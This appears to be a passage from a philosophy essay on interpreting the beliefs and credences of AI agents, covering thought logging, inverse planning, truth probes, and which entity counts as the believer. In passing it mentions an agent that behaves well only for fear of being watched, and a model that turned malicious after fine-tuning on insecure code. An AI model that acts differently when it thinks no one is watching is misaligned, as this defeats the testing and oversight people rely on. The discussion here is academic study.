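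*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, raises this problem for Chalmers's proposal of *thought logging*, in which a program would list an AI system's goals, judgements and credences as it works. A log of a chess program might record the goal of winning and a credence of 0.8 that a certain move will achieve it. The abstract objects that incompatible sets of attitudes may make equally good sense of the system's behaviour and internal organisation. The log would then depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that one must either abandon the interpretationist approach or defend much stricter constraints.

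Chalmers's best reply is that he relies on more than making behaviour look rational. Many theories of mental content also consider what information a state carries, which depends on what normally causes it. Suppose one quantity inside the betting system changes with the evidence for the event but not with the payoffs, while another changes with the payoffs but not with the evidence. An interpreter would have a reason to identify the first with credence and the second with utility, even though the bets alone allow other divisions. But Chalmers admits that nobody has a complete theory of this kind, so some indeterminacy may remain. A log could still list the alternatives, which would be better than choosing one arbitrarily, though less than he hopes for.

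Indeterminacy is also less common than a failed test may suggest. One of the two agents that left the confidential file alone did so only because it feared being caught, so the two would behave differently if they believed nobody was watching. Even an interpretationist should therefore say that there is a fact about which agent is being tested, even though the test has not revealed it.

### When prediction is enough

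Goldstein and Lederman's interpretationism gives the most direct argument that a system really has the beliefs that successful inverse planning attributes to it, because its criterion for having beliefs is predictive success. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that the attributions must also be coherent and relatively simple, and that the interpreter must not divide the system too finely. These conditions rule out an interpretation with a new desire for every action.

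One might object that prediction is too easy a test to pass. An audience can predict what an actor playing Hamlet will do by supposing that he believes his uncle killed his father. An interpretationist can answer that this supposition no longer predicts his behaviour at the interval, when he goes to his dressing room and asks for tea. A better interpretation attributes to him a desire to perform the play, which explains his behaviour both on stage and at the interval. This answer is convincing for actors because they have lives outside the theatre. It is less clear that anything more stable explains all the characters a language model can play.

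Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour is a good enough basis in the first place. They argue that language models may have no preferences, cannot receive the payments that make human bets informative, and have little power to change the world. They propose looking for an internal representation of truth, by which the model marks a claim as true or false, or gives it a level of confidence, and uses this mark in deciding what to write. The representation is more belief-like the better it meets four criteria:

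- **Accuracy:** it should mostly be right about questions to which the model can be expected to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it should roughly obey the rules of logic and probability, and treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" like "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding should work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
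- **Use:** it should help to determine what the model writes.

They do not think one criterion is enough. In earlier work, they examined probes that other researchers had trained to detect true statements. The probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once the set included negated statements. Coherence alone is also too weak, because a model that marked the statements most Westerners believe might be about as coherent as one that marked the true ones.

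Inverse planning builds in something like coherence and use, but it does not require accuracy. The student who expected Mexican food was wrong, and BToM could attribute that false belief to him because it was a reasonable mistake. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that Lewis's charity is also closer to reasonableness than to truth. They choose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains a model's success. Accuracy is a good criterion for beliefs about well-known facts, such as capital cities, but not for the beliefs of an agent that has yet to see what is behind the building.

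The case against relying on behaviour is weaker than it was in 2024. Language models now act as agents over many steps. Smolin and Wilder also told strong models the payoffs without delivering them, and predicted the models' decisions from a single credence. There is still a case for examining a model's internals, because internal evidence might sometimes distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour.

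Friedman and Duede argue that internal evidence has a matching weakness. A person may *accept* a claim, treating it as good enough to act on, without believing it. Philosophers hold that belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. A state of acceptance could meet all four criteria to a fair degree, so a probe that finds a state meeting them does not show that the model believes anything. To tell belief from acceptance, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and watch what the model does.

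Inverse planning makes their test more precise, because caution at high stakes is not by itself a sign of mere acceptance. Suppose an agent can check whether a file has a backup before deleting it. The interpreter assumes that checking lowers the agent's utility by 1 and that losing a file without a backup lowers it by 10. If the agent deletes the file without checking, its credence in a backup is above 0.9. If it checks when the loss would be 100, a credence of 0.95 explains both choices. But if it also checks when the loss would be 100 and checking lowers its utility by 20, its credence must be below 0.8, so no fixed credence fits all three decisions. The interpreter then has evidence that the agent merely accepted that there was a backup when little was at stake, unless the assumed numbers misstate the agent's utilities.

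A defender of probes could reply that researchers can vary the stakes and the evidence while recording activations, and train better probes on the results. Friedman and Duede see this as a research task in itself, and they want to combine internal methods with behavioural ones. The combination is promising because each method supplies something the other lacks. Chalmers notes that researchers have used probes to find belief-like states but have no obvious way to extend the probes to goals. A state that represents truck M behind the building might be a belief, a wish or a supposition. If the state leads the agent towards the building when it has been told to find M, and away from the building when told to avoid M, the state is working as a belief.

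### What has the belief

All these arguments assume that the interpreter knows which actions belong to one agent. Beckmann and Butlin describe several things that might have the beliefs, and the interpreter would group the data differently for each.

| Possible believer | Actions to interpret together | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model, defined by its architecture and weights | Everything it produces in any conversation | Its behaviour may vary too much for one set of beliefs and desires |
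| A physical instance, the hardware running the model | Everything that hardware produces | It may serve many conversations at once, and one conversation may move between servers |
| A virtual instance, the model running in one conversation | That conversation | A user may prompt it into a sudden change of character |
| A thread, one conversation even if the provider switches models | That conversation, across all the models | The new model does not inherit the old one's internal states |
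| A persona, a stable character that the model adopts | Whatever the model does as that character | The interpreter has to recognise the character |

The two-truck example shows how much the grouping matters. Suppose a model faces that choice in two separate conversations, with the same information. It goes to look for M in one and eats at K in the other. With equal priors and β = 0.5, the results are:

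| Data | Probability that it wants M | Probability of the high credence |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation in which it looks | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| The conversation in which it stays | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Both, treated as one agent's actions | 0.47 | 0.34 |

When the interpreter combines the two conversations, the most probable hypothesis, at 0.40, is that the agent wants M but doubts that M is there. That hypothesis would not have ranked first based on either conversation alone. If the two instances have different beliefs or desires, the combined result may describe neither of them.

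Behaviour provides some evidence about which grouping is better. The probability of seeing one look and one stay, in that order, is 0.10 if both conversations share one belief and one desire, and 0.23 if each conversation has its own, so the result favours separate states by 2.3 to 1. Two looks would have favoured shared states by 2 to 1. But even if two instances share a belief, they are not necessarily one believer, since two people can also share a belief.

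Beckmann and Butlin consider the virtual instance a strong candidate because a model processing a conversation keeps drawing on internal information from earlier in the text. They cite an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with one that ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line and influenced the words leading up to "rabbit". If the provider had switched models partway through, the new model would have reread the text but might have ended the line with "habit". Such a switch would also mislead an observer using BToM, which assumes that desires stay fixed and that beliefs change only with new evidence.

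Beckmann and Butlin think that two views based on personas are just as serious, one tied to the instance and one to the model. Part of the evidence is an experiment in which GPT-4o, after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, gave malicious or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, while versions trained on secure code gave none. Later work traced such changes to internal directions that correspond to character traits. They also cite evidence that the direction representing whether a claim is true depends on the persona. If so, a probe measures what the current character treats as true, and an interpreter should not combine a helpful assistant's actions with a villain's, even within one conversation.

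Grouping actions by persona could make the interpretation impossible to refute. If an agent looks for M five times and then stays at K, an interpreter could always attribute the sixth choice to a different persona. To prevent this, the interpreter should identify the persona from something other than the choice, such as the model's activations before it chooses.

Internal and behavioural evidence may concern different things. Goldstein and Levinstein tend to ask about the representations in the underlying language model and about how the chatbot built on it is disposed to act. An interpreter who combines a probe's reading with an inverse planner's estimate has to assume that both describe the same believer.

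### An uncertain interpreter and an uncertain agent

A report that an agent's credence is 0.6 may mean that the agent is unsure, or only that the interpreter is. In the two-truck example, the hypotheses gave the agent a credence of either 0.9 or 0.1. After the agent went to look, the interpreter assigned a probability of 0.77 to the higher credence, so the posterior mean of the agent's credence was 0.72. No hypothesis gave the agent a credence of 0.77 or 0.72, so both numbers describe the interpreter's state of information.

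The difference affects what the interpreter should predict. Suppose the interpreter knows that an agent wants M, and β is again 0.5. The table compares three situations, each with an average credence of 0.6 that M is there, and gives the probabilities of the outcomes in three new conversations.

| The agent's credence | Looks in a given conversation | Looks in all three | Looks in none |
|---|---|---|---|
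| 0.6 in every conversation | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.005 |
| The same in every conversation, either 0.9 (probability 0.625) or 0.1 (probability 0.375) | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Varies between conversations, 0.9 in 62.5 per cent of them and 0.1 in the rest | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

If the agent's credence is 0.6, it will almost certainly look at least once. If its credence is fixed at either 0.9 or 0.1 and the interpreter does not know which, the chance that it will never look is nearly one in five. An interpreter who kept only the average credence would underestimate that chance by a factor of about 40.

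More observations also have different effects in the two cases. When the credence is fixed but unknown, a single look raises the interpreter's average from 0.6 to 0.81, although the agent is no more confident than before. After a few more conversations, the interpreter will usually know which credence the agent has. When the credence varies between conversations, more observations show how often each value occurs, but the credence in the next conversation could still be either one.
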